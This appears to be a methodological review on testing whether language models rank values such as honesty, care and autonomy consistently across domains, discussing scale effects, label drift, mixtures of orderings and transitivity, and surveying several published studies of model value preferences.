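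Models with different names may be the same model. Two of the 20 in *GYROval*, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, had identical results on all 214 scenarios that they answered. Testing more models also doesn't add domains. If the value orderings of all 20 models fail to transfer to the family domain, the cause may be one unusual set of family scenarios.

The researcher should fix the domains, the main score and the threshold before collecting any answers, because each can determine the result. In the example, dropping the family domain as "unrepresentative" would raise the global share from 29% to 75%. The choice of score matters too, because the transferred ordering beats a coin flip on accuracy but not on log loss.

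A threshold needs a unit as well as a number. For example, the researcher could require the ordering to recover at least half of the own-domain improvement, with a scenario-level interval entirely above zero. Meeting this threshold would support a claim only about the domains studied. Other reasonable analyses are worth reporting alongside the planned one. *GYROval*, for example, repeated its calculations under 48 combinations of choices about refusals, duplicates and averaging.

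## Reading a failed test: other causes than domain-specific values

In the invented example, the model chooses honesty over care in 65% of medical conflicts but only 35% of family conflicts. The permutation test makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the model may still rank the two values the same way in both domains. Both tests also rely on assumptions about the noise, the value labels and the scenarios, and any of these could be wrong.

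Economists have the same problem when they study attitudes to risk. People choose the safer of two bets more often than the prices they put on the bets imply, which led some researchers to conclude that people have no stable preferences. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that stable preferences can produce this mismatch when choices and prices are both noisy. Even under their strongest assumptions about noise, only 20% of 323 earlier experiments differed significantly from what stable preferences allow. But when they used data linking each person's choices to that person's own prices, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groupings. They warn that any such rejection may be due to wrong assumptions rather than unstable preferences.

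### Differences in scale

Suppose three values have utilities of 1, 0 and −1 in one domain and 0.4, 0 and −0.4 in another. The order is the same, but the gaps in the second domain are 40% as wide. The average utilities across the two domains are 0.7, 0 and −0.7, with a mean square of 0.327, and each domain's departures from these averages have a mean square of 0.06. In a decomposition without a scale term, domain-by-value interaction therefore makes up 0.06/0.387, or 16%, of the utility variance. If the researcher treats the two domains as a sample, the figure is 31%.

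The prediction test can fail completely even when the value ordering is the same in both domains. Utilities from the first domain predict choices in the second with a log loss of 0.725, worse than a coin flip, even though the right value has the higher utility in every pair. Multiplying the utilities by 0.4 lowers the loss to 0.655, the best possible.

*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes a pure scale effect as one that moves all the weights up or down together, so that some people's choices are simply more random than others'. Hess and Rose point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that the weights then correlate perfectly. Scale therefore can't explain the differences in the invented example, where the utilities correlate at 0.76 between medicine and work, 0.19 between medicine and family, and −0.50 between work and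 family.

To check whether the domains differ only in scale, the researcher fits one set of utilities with a scale factor for each domain, fixing one factor at 1, and compares this fit with one that gives each domain its own utilities. With three values and three domains, the scale model has four free parameters and the separate-utilities model has six, which leaves two degrees of freedom for testing whether the gaps between utilities are proportional across domains.

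A simpler check is to find the best multiplier for the transferred utilities on half of the held-out scenarios and score it on the other half. This helps explain why the forecast failed, although it is no longer a forecast for an unseen domain. For the family domain, the best multiplier was zero, so rescaling the utility gaps from medicine and work doesn't make them useful for prediction.

A scale factor close to zero can also hide a real disagreement. In the invented example, adding scale factors raises the share of squared utilities that one ordering accounts for from 53% to 83%. But the fit sets the family's scale factor to zero, as if the model had no priorities there, when it actually puts care first. The researcher should therefore check what remains unexplained in each domain.

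Even when the gaps are proportional, the cause may be either weaker priorities or noisier choices. Hess and Rose explain that only the product of scale and weights can be estimated from choices. They accept models that tie scale to something measured, such as the domain, but warn that real differences in the weights can be mistaken for differences in scale. A stronger tendency to favor one option position in a domain also narrows the gaps there, even with counterbalancing. None of these causes would reverse a preference, for example from 65% for honesty to 65% for care.

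### Labels that change meaning

"Autonomy" may refer to consent to treatment in medicine and to control over one's own tasks at work. A model could rank consent high and control over tasks low in every domain, but using one label for both would make it seem to rank autonomy higher in medicine than at work.

Mislabelled scenarios can have the same effect. Suppose the model has utilities of 0.8 for honesty, 0.2 for care and −1.0 for autonomy in every domain, but 30% of the work options labelled "autonomy" really serve care. At work, the apparent gap between honesty and autonomy falls from 1.8 to 1.35, and that between care and autonomy falls from 1.2 to 0.79. The gap between honesty and care stays at 0.6. Autonomy therefore seems about 0.4 stronger at work, and a real increase would look almost identical.

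The physicians who relabelled Chandak and colleagues' clinical dilemmas often disagreed, but 83% of their disagreements were about whether a value was at stake, not whether an option promoted or violated it. The researchers simulated this kind of error by randomly changing labels to "neutral". Changing 5% of the labels moved the estimated value shares by an average of 2.3 percentage points, and changing 30% moved them by 7.5 points. With the new labels, the value rankings of most models changed, but the ranking of models by their distance from a panel of physicians stayed largely the same.

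Label drift shifts every gap involving the affected value, so the researcher should look for an interaction concentrated in one value. The researcher can then split that value into narrower ones, such as consent and control over tasks, have raters apply them without seeing the model's choices, and refit. If each narrower value has the same utility in every domain where it occurs, the original label caused the difference. This check works only if some of the narrower values occur in more than one domain. If consent appears only in medicine and control over tasks only at work, there is no common value to compare.

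### Stakes and judgments of fact

A model may also give honesty and care the same weight everywhere but expect the truth to do more good in a hospital than in a family. Suppose raters score how much good and how much harm the truth would do in each scenario, and the log-odds of choosing honesty are

0.6 + 0.6 × (good − harm)

In the invented example, the model follows the same rule in both domains. It chooses honesty 65% of the time when good and harm are equal in a medical case, and 35% of the time when harm exceeds good by two points in a family case.

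High stakes can change a model's priorities even when the subject stays the same. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* tested ten models on the same conflicts with and without a prompt that required an immediate, binding choice to prevent "systemic failure". Under pressure, all ten models gave security more priority and hedonism less. Tradition fell in nine models and achievement rose in nine. The prompt combined high stakes with time pressure and a ban on compromise, so the study can't isolate the effect of stakes. It also used another model's ratings of how strongly each response expressed a value, rather than counts of choices.

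*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists other features that shift people's moral judgments, including emotional salience, the framing of outcomes and the closeness of the relationship. Family scenarios usually involve closer relationships than work scenarios, so the researcher should have raters score closeness too.

The facts of a case can matter much more than its wording. When Chandak and colleagues reworded the value-related sentences in a set of clinical dilemmas, three models changed their recommendations less than 9% of the time on average, compared with 3% when given the original again. Reversing the ethical meaning of those sentences changed 23% of the recommendations.

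The researcher can add the ratings of good and harm to the regression and check whether the domain-by-value interaction shrinks. This works only if the ratings overlap between domains. If telling the truth does more harm than good in every family scenario and in no medical one, the regression can't separate the effect of harm from that of the domain. A better check is to write high-stakes and low-stakes versions of each scenario in every domain and state the consequences in the text. The researcher can also ask the model to rate how likely and how serious the consequences are, using a separate conversation because a model that has already chosen may give ratings that justify its choice.

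### Fixed rules and refusals

Suppose the model always tells the truth when a patient's consent depends on it, and otherwise chooses honesty over care 35% of the time in every domain. If the consent rule applies to 45% of the medical scenarios, the model chooses honesty in about 65% of them (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.35). The invented rates could therefore also come from a rule that applies in only one domain.

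Choices in individual scenarios can reveal such a rule. If there is one, the model will choose honesty every time in some medical scenarios, however bad the consequences of honesty are. The researcher should have raters mark the scenarios that a rule could settle, then refit without them. If the remaining medical choices match the family choices, the rule explains the difference. Unanimous answers alone don't prove a rule exists, because many models repeat the same answer to the same prompt.

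Refusals can also change the result, and the researcher should calculate by how much. Suppose the model answers 15 of 20 family scenarios and chooses honesty in nine, or 60%. Counting all five refusals as choices of care lowers that to 45%, and counting them as choices of honesty raises it to 70%. If the difference from medicine disappears at any point in this range, the result is inconclusive. Refusals hardly matter in some scenario sets. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the options.

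### Mixtures of orderings

A model may have several orderings and switch between them from answer to answer. Suppose one ordering puts honesty 1.5 above care and another puts care 1.5 above honesty. If the model uses the honesty-first ordering for 73% of medical answers and 27% of family answers, honesty wins 65% of the time in medical answers and 35% in family answers. The orderings are the same in both domains, and only how often the model uses each one differs. A variance decomposition would count the difference in win rates as domain-by-value interaction.

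With equal weights, honesty would win half the time and the model would look indifferent, even though it had a clear priority in every answer. A hidden mixture can therefore look like a small scale factor. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in about 89,000 votes on which of two language models had given the better response. In a single ranking fitted to all the votes, no model in the top 50 had more than a 53% chance of beating another. Separate rankings for each language had much wider gaps between models. Small groups of votes can produce wide gaps by chance, but the gaps were much narrower in random groups of votes than in the language groups.

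Chawla and colleagues rejected a single ordering for nearly every combination of seven models and four tasks, and they also looked for mixtures within each model. The models compared jokes, city populations, half-lives and people a runaway car could hit. The last task used characters from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on accidents with self-driving cars. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

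If a usually beats b and b usually beats c, the transitivity test requires a's win rate over c to be at least as high as both of those rates. It has four steps:

1. Rank the items by their average win rate.
2. For every three items in that order, calculate how far the third rate falls short of the requirement, counting zero if it doesn't, and average the shortfalls.
3. Fit a curve that makes an item's chance of winning depend only on the difference in average win rates, and simulate 1,000 sets of choices from it.
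4. Count how many simulated sets have an average shortfall at least as large as the real one.

The models still failed when the researchers tested each prompt version and option order separately. Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings:

P(a over b) = Σ π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(u_k(a) − u_k(b))))]

Here π_k is the share of answers that follow ordering k, u_k contains its utilities, and α_k is the share of those answers that are coin flips. The effective number of orderings summarises the mixture. It is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally.

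The table shows the Moral Machine results. The middle column gives the typical shortfall beyond what chance would produce, with prompt and order fixed.

| Model | Excess shortfall, percentage points | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.89 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.86 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.81 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.93 |
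| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.00 |

The two measures don't rise together. Gemma 4 31B fails the transitivity test but has only one ordering in the mixture fit, so a mixture doesn't explain its failure. DeepSeek-R1's figure of 4.89 is uncertain because the researchers allowed at most five orderings, and their method was less accurate on simulated data with five. The fit for Qwen 2.5 had convergence problems.

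The strongest evidence for mixtures is the five-fold test on held-out pairs, in which the mixture usually did at least as well as a single ordering, even one that allowed for coin flips. The gains were small or absent on jokes and cities. But a model can have several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about a fact.

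Chawla and colleagues fitted each task separately, so their results don't show whether the weights of value orderings vary between domains. To test this, a researcher could fit shared orderings with different weights in each domain and compare them with separate utilities for every domain. With three values and three domains, two shared orderings require seven parameters and separate utilities require only six, so the shared orderings aren't simpler. With six values and ten domains, the shared orderings require 20 parameters and the separate utilities require 50. If the shared orderings then predict held-out pairs as well as the separate utilities do, the domain probably affects how often the language model uses each ordering.

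### What the transitivity test excludes

Chawla and colleagues' condition is strong stochastic transitivity, the strictest of three versions that *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines. If honesty beats care 65% of the time and care beats autonomy 77% of the time, strong transitivity requires honesty to beat autonomy at least 77% of the time. The moderate version requires more than 65%, and the weak version at least 50%.

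Failing the strong version rules out a single utility scale with independent, identically distributed noise. It doesn't rule out every random-utility model, because transitivity follows from the noise being both independent and identically distributed, as *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) points out.

Some pairs may be harder to compare than others. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes the moderate utility model, which divides each utility gap by a distance between the two options. Suppose the utilities are the usual 0.8, 0.2 and −1.0, and the distance is 2 between honesty and autonomy and 1 for the other pairs. The gap between honesty and autonomy is then 1.8/2 = 0.9, so honesty wins 71% of the time. The three rates fail the strong version but pass the moderate one, even though a single set of utilities produced them.

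This model can't explain a cycle like the one in GPT-OSS's choices about the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because a cycle breaks even weak transitivity. Noise can produce cycles if it differs in shape between options or is correlated between them. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate correlated noise from a mixture.

Pooling domains with different orderings can also break transitivity, so the researcher should run the test within each domain.

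### Passing for the wrong reasons

A model can also pass both tests without having a global ordering, for example because the domains are too similar. Suppose a researcher keeps the family domain but replaces medicine and work with surgery, nursing, dentistry and pharmacy, all of which have the medical utilities. The mean log loss across the five domains falls from 0.715 in the original example to 0.605, and the share recovered rises from −18% to 66%. The family forecast is still worse than a coin flip, but it now counts for only a fifth of the average.

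To check for this, the researcher should leave out related domains together. If all four medical domains form one group and the family domain forms the other, the mean loss rises to 0.777.

One extreme value can also make the predictions score well when the other values change order between domains. Suppose honesty, care and autonomy have utilities of 1.8, 1.2 and −3.0 in medicine, and 1.2, 1.8 and −3.0 in the family. The model prefers honesty to care in medicine but reverses that preference in the family. The medical utilities still predict family choices with 78% accuracy and recover 86% of the own-domain improvement, and the global share of the utility variance is 97%. These figures are high almost entirely because autonomy loses nearly every conflict in both domains. For conflicts between honesty and care alone, the log loss is 0.825, which is worse than a coin flip.

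Broad lists of values often include values like this. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, power and hedonism ranked lowest of the ten values for both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, the two models whose full rankings it reports. The researcher should therefore drop each value in turn, repeat both tests, and report the results for each pair.

A shared instruction can also create an ordering. In the same study, instructing these two models to follow one value above all others moved that value to first place in all 20 cases. If every scenario comes with a system prompt that puts honesty first, the tests may measure obedience to the prompt. Repeating the tests with a neutral prompt will show how much of the ordering remains.

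### From result to conclusion

| Result | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The forecast has a high log loss, but one positive multiplier per domain corrects it | The gaps between values are proportional; the model has weaker priorities or noisier choices in some domains |
| All gaps involving one value shift, and narrower labels remove the shift | The original label covered different considerations |
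| The difference disappears when stakes and consequences match | The model's priorities may be the same, but the consequences or its judgment of them differ |
| The difference disappears without the scenarios that a rule could settle | A rule overrides the ordering in one domain |
| The difference depends on how the researcher counts refusals | The result is inconclusive |
| Strong transitivity fails within a domain | One utility scale with independent, identically distributed noise doesn't fit that domain; a mixture is one possible cause |
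| Shared orderings with different weights predict as well as separate utilities | The domain may affect how often the model uses each ordering |
| The prediction succeeds, but fails without one value or when related domains are left out together | The evidence supports one extreme value or a group of similar domains, not a global ordering |
| A reversal between two values remains after all these checks | The model probably ranks those values differently in the domains studied |

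## What published studies show about value priorities across domains

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that fits value utilities on some domains, predicts a language model's choices in another, and estimates the domain-by-value interaction, though one may exist. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities in four domains but tested each set only within its own domain. Tim reported accuracies of 62% to 88% on LessWrong, but these come from random splits.

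The closest evidence comes from studies that change the context of a value judgment in some other way. The table lists what each one changed, what it compared and which models it tested.

| Study | Models | What changed | What it compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trhlik and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Five writing contexts | Utilities of 50 outcomes |
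| *Growth First, Care Second?* | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Four advice forums | Win rates of four values |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6, GLM-4.5 | Five subjects | How often models chose each of ten values |
| *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and two versions each of GPT (5.2 and 5.6 Sol), DeepSeek (V3.2 and V4-Pro), Qwen-Max (3 and 3.7) and Doubao-Seed (1.6 and 2.0-Lite) | Questionnaire or concrete conflict | Ratings of ten values |
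| Chetvergov and colleagues | 35 open-weight configurations, including Qwen3.6 27B and GLM-4.7 | Four datasets, several answer formats | Ratings and later choices |
| *GYROval* | 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seven subjects, four roles | The order of the models |

### The same outcomes in five writing contexts

Trhlik and colleagues ran a smaller version of Mazeika and colleagues' utility experiment, with 50 outcomes in six categories such as human life, money and world events. Each model chose between two outcomes while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or while answering a plain question. A line before the options named the task, and a line after them told the model to reason within it. Each model compared every pair 20 times per context, ten times in each order. The researchers fitted a separate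 Thurstone model to each context and set the utility of "no change" to zero in each.

The rankings from two contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other changed by a factor of 2.47.

These results are compatible because a rank correlation over 50 outcomes barely registers small moves. Spearman's correlation is

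1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of outcomes and d is the number of places each one moves. The average outcome moved 2.5 places. If all 50 had moved exactly that far, the correlation would still be 0.985. A correlation of 0.96 corresponds to a root-mean-square move of about four places, so some outcomes moved much further than the average.

The 60.8% also counts an outcome if it moved significantly in any of ten comparisons between contexts. On average, 21.9% of outcomes moved significantly in a single comparison.

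The choice of outcomes also helps keep the correlation between contexts high, because models generally rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt, whatever they are writing. Within the human-life category, which covers deaths averted and years of life added in seven world regions, the average correlation between contexts is 0.88. For Qwen3, the lowest correlation between two contexts in this category is only 0.42.

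Exchange rates between outcomes can change while their ranking stays the same. Suppose outcome A has a utility of 2.0 and outcome B has 1.0 when the model answers a plain question. In a Reddit post, A stays at 2.0 but B falls to 0.4. One A is then worth five Bs instead of two, a 2.5-fold shift, but A still ranks above B.

A difference in scale can't explain such a shift, because halving every utility leaves their ratios the same. Sampling error can explain part of it, because the 2.47-fold figure compares the highest of five estimated rates with the lowest, and these would differ somewhat even if the context had no effect. Ratios also become unstable when a utility is close to zero, which may be why the shift exceeds 38-fold for 5% of pairs. The average shift between two contexts is smaller, at 1.55-fold for the median pair.

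If utilities are equally spread out in every context, the correlation between two contexts equals V/(V + I), the utilities-only global share with contexts in place of domains. Treating the rank correlation of 0.96 as an ordinary correlation gives a share of about 96%. Utilities fitted on four of the contexts would therefore almost certainly predict choices in the fifth better than a coin flip. Anyone could check this prediction with the data Trhlik and colleagues released.

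V is large here because the outcomes range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Values that people would seriously weigh against each other, such as honesty, care and autonomy, are closer together, so departures of the same size would make up a larger share of the variance.

Despite such a high share, some important priorities changed between contexts. In six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so in two regions when writing a video blog script, and in none in the other three contexts.

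In a second experiment, the researchers asked models which of two countries had, for example, better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. With Llama 3.3 70B, 37% of the tests comparing two writing contexts found a significant difference, compared with 10% when they paraphrased the prompt and 5% when they changed the temperature. About 5% of tests would be significant by chance at the usual threshold, so temperature had no visible effect. Compared with their average rankings, all five models ranked Global South countries higher in video blog scripts and Global North countries higher in reply to a plain question. An ordering fitted only to plain questions may therefore not match the average across tasks.

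This is good evidence that the writing context matters, but it doesn't show how values compare between medicine and the family, because the outcomes stayed the same. Trhlik and colleagues also note that they can't tell a change in the model's own preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. Their variance decomposition of free-form texts, with components for the model, the context and their interaction, covered emotions and personality traits rather than values.

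### The same values in different subjects

*Growth First, Care Second?* comes closer to a test across domains because its four forums differ in subject and audience. The models answered at a temperature of zero, and about 92.5% of their choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

Exploration & Growth had a higher win rate than Benevolence & Connection in every forum. The difference was significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and forum, the exception being DeepSeek in the men's forum (p = 0.10). An ordering fitted on three forums would probably rank these two values correctly in the fourth. But each win rate is an average over conflicts with three other values, so the result doesn't show how often Exploration & Growth wins directly against Benevolence & Connection.

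The relative strength of security and growth was less stable, as all three models favoured security more in the women's forum and growth more in the career forum. A shift in how the models resolve conflicts between these two values could account for both findings, because each choice of security over growth raises security's average and lowers growth's.

The evidence for the shift is also weaker than the agreement among three models suggests. Four values and six pairs of forums give 24 comparisons per model, of which about one would be significant by chance. GPT-4o's p-values are 0.040 for security and 0.038 for growth, and neither would be significant after correcting for 24 tests. Gemini's are 0.004 and 0.006. All three models answered the same posts, so an unusual set of career posts would affect them all. As the lists of frequent conflicts showed, security also often means something different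 in a career post than in a relationship post.

Huang and colleagues used a more balanced design. They collected 600 Reddit posts on each of five subjects: work, finance, education, relationships and everyday ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 each wrote one action for each of ten values. The researchers divided the 20 actions into five four-option questions, and no question had two options for the same value.

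The ten models' overall value profiles correlate almost perfectly, but each model's priorities could still differ between domains. If every model chose achievement often in questions about work and rarely in questions about relationships, their overall profiles would still match.

In one analysis, the researchers compared subjects by computing a separate profile for each model in each subject. They then used principal component analysis to plot the 50 profiles in two dimensions. The profiles formed two compact clusters, one for relationships and ethics and the other for work, finance and education. For these ten models, the profiles therefore separated more clearly by subject than by model.

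This is the most direct sign that value choices depend on the subject, but its cause is uncertain. In one post, a mother learns that her ex-partner plans to take their three-year-old to meet his new girlfriend. The options include proposing a meeting to clarify their agreement about new partners and reminding him of family traditions. A model may pick the meeting because it's more practical advice, whatever value it represents. If actions written for tradition make poor advice about relationships but reasonable advice about work, tradition will seem weaker in relationships. A plot of two clusters also doesn't show how large the difference in utilities is.

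The data are public and would suit both tests of a global ordering. The 45 pairs of values should each meet about 400 times per subject if the options were spread evenly, which is closer to a crossed design than the scenario sets compared earlier. The Bradley-Terry formula extends to four options:

P(a) = exp(u(a)) / [exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)) + exp(u(c)) + exp(u(d))]

A researcher could then leave out each subject in turn. With four options, random guessing has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386, compared with 0.693 for two options. Five subjects are few, but they would give a first estimate of I for actual values.

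*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* also places each of its 12 value conflicts in public, professional and personal domains. It has only one scenario template for each combination, so the effect of an odd template could be mistaken for an effect of the domain. Power and achievement conflict only with universalism and benevolence, and the other six values conflict only among themselves, so choices in these scenarios cannot determine whether a model ranks security above benevolence. Researchers could still use the scenarios to test separate orderings of the first four values and the other six.

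### Ratings, choices and free answers

Chetvergov and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings predict its choices. The model rated each response to a situation separately, by picking one of six phrases. Later it chose between two responses, which were shown in both orders. A choice scored 1 if the model picked the response it had rated higher, 0 if it picked the other and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. The researchers averaged these scores within each of the four datasets, subtracted 0.5 and averaged the four results.

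The researchers could calculate this for 17 of the 35 configurations. The median was 0.228, so in the median configuration choices agreed with ratings about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Ten of the 17 met every condition for a general claim, including that the effect keep its sign whichever dataset they left out.

That requirement was easy to meet because the effect was positive in all four datasets for all 17 configurations, so the average over any three datasets was also positive. The other seven must therefore have failed for another reason, such as too many unreadable answers. A leave-one-domain-out prediction test would be much harder to pass because it requires predicting individual choices correctly, not just the sign of an average.

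The result also does not show that a model orders its values the same way across domains. Suppose a model rates the truthful answer higher when a patient asks about her scan, and the comforting answer higher when a grandmother asks about her sweater. If it then chooses the answer it rated higher each time, its ratings predict its choices perfectly, even though it has put honesty above care in one domain and below it in the other.

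In another part of the study, the researchers did try to predict choices across datasets. They trained simple predictors on the models' internal activations for one dataset and tested them on another. Predictors of ratings transferred well, but predictors of choices did worse than a baseline with shuffled labels, by a median of 12 percentage points in balanced accuracy. This failure is weak evidence against a global ordering, because activations may encode a choice differently in each dataset even if the same value priorities produced it.

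Value rankings also changed with the answer format. The median correlation between a model's rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. On average, conformity and benevolence ranked highest in ratings, self-direction and conformity in choices, and benevolence and security in free answers. These rankings rely on an automatic scorer that detected no value in almost half of the free answers, and the researchers treat them as exploratory.

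*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* found only weak correlations between the value preferences in short and long answers from five small model families: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and OLMo 7B. The study estimated preferences from the chosen actions in short answers and from the order of the arguments in long answers, assuming that the most important values come first. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the difference in measurement methods.

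Newer models' value priorities also change with the test format. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, benevolence and tradition gained relative priority in all ten models when the test changed from a questionnaire to concrete conflicts, while power and conformity lost priority in nine. A ranking from a questionnaire is thus a poor substitute for an ordering fitted to choices, even without any differences between domains.

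### Stable rankings of models

*GYROval* uses a fully crossed design to rank models rather than values. Each scenario sets two cultural values against each other, either obedience against personal freedom or religious against secular authority. The design crosses seven subjects with four roles, such as adviser or judge of someone else's behaviour, and eight narrower themes within the two conflicts. A model's score is the share of its answers that favour personal freedom or secular authority. The rankings of the 20 models agreed across subjects, and across roles, more than chance would explain.

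Models can keep the same ranking across domains even when their value priorities reverse. Suppose three models choose honesty over care in 80%, 70% and 60% of medical conflicts, and in 45%, 35% and 25% of family conflicts. Ranked by how often they choose honesty, the models are in the same order in both domains, but all three usually favor honesty in medical conflicts and care in family conflicts.

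Scores in *GYROval* varied with the subject of the scenario and the model's role. On average, models picked the second option, which usually represents freedom or secular authority, in 76% of family scenarios and 55% of scientific ones. The share was 80% when models judged someone else's behaviour and 57% when they acted on a user's behalf. It crossed 50% for some models, including GPT-5, which picked the second option in 79% of family scenarios but only 40% of education scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed above 68% in every subject.

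GPT-5's reversal is one of the largest among many possible comparisons. Each subject has only 32 scenarios, so the difference between two subjects has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The family scenarios may also have made the freer or more secular option more attractive. The options always appeared in the same order, so a tendency to choose the second one may have raised all the scores, but it would explain the difference between subjects only if that tendency varied by subject.

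### Stable core or context dependence

The evidence for a stable core of value priorities comes mostly from values or outcomes that are ranked far apart. Models keep the broad order of outcomes from one writing context to the next, and growth ranks above connection in four forums. Values near the bottom also tend to stay there. In the study by Chetvergov and colleagues, power came last in both choices and free answers. These results make it unlikely that a model's orderings in different contexts are unrelated.

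These results are much weaker evidence for identical utilities. Exchange rates shift between writing contexts, value profiles cluster by subject, and security gains priority relative to growth when the forum changes. Each finding has another possible explanation, such as noisy ratios, impractical options or a change in what "security" means. But the studies use different methods and models, so such explanations are unlikely to account for all the findings. There is also evidence against a single ordering within one context, since Chawla and colleagues often predicted choices at least as well with a mixture as with a single ordering.

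The studies rank care differently. Benevolence & Connection had the lowest win rate in *Growth First, Care Second?*, but benevolence was one of the top two values in the ratings and free answers that Chetvergov and colleagues collected. The studies tested different models and used different labels, so this difference doesn't prove that any one model changes its priorities. But it makes a general claim such as "language models put care last" hard to defend.

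A shared core with domain deviations fits this evidence best, but how well the core predicts depends on the size of the deviations. In Chiu and colleagues' results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, truthfulness led care by 0.6 in log-odds. Suppose this is the global gap and the deviations are normally distributed. The gap will then reverse in about 2% of new domains if I is 0.04, and in about 27% if I is 0.48, as in the invented example. We can't tell from these studies which figure is closer to the truth, because none of them estimates I for values across subjects.
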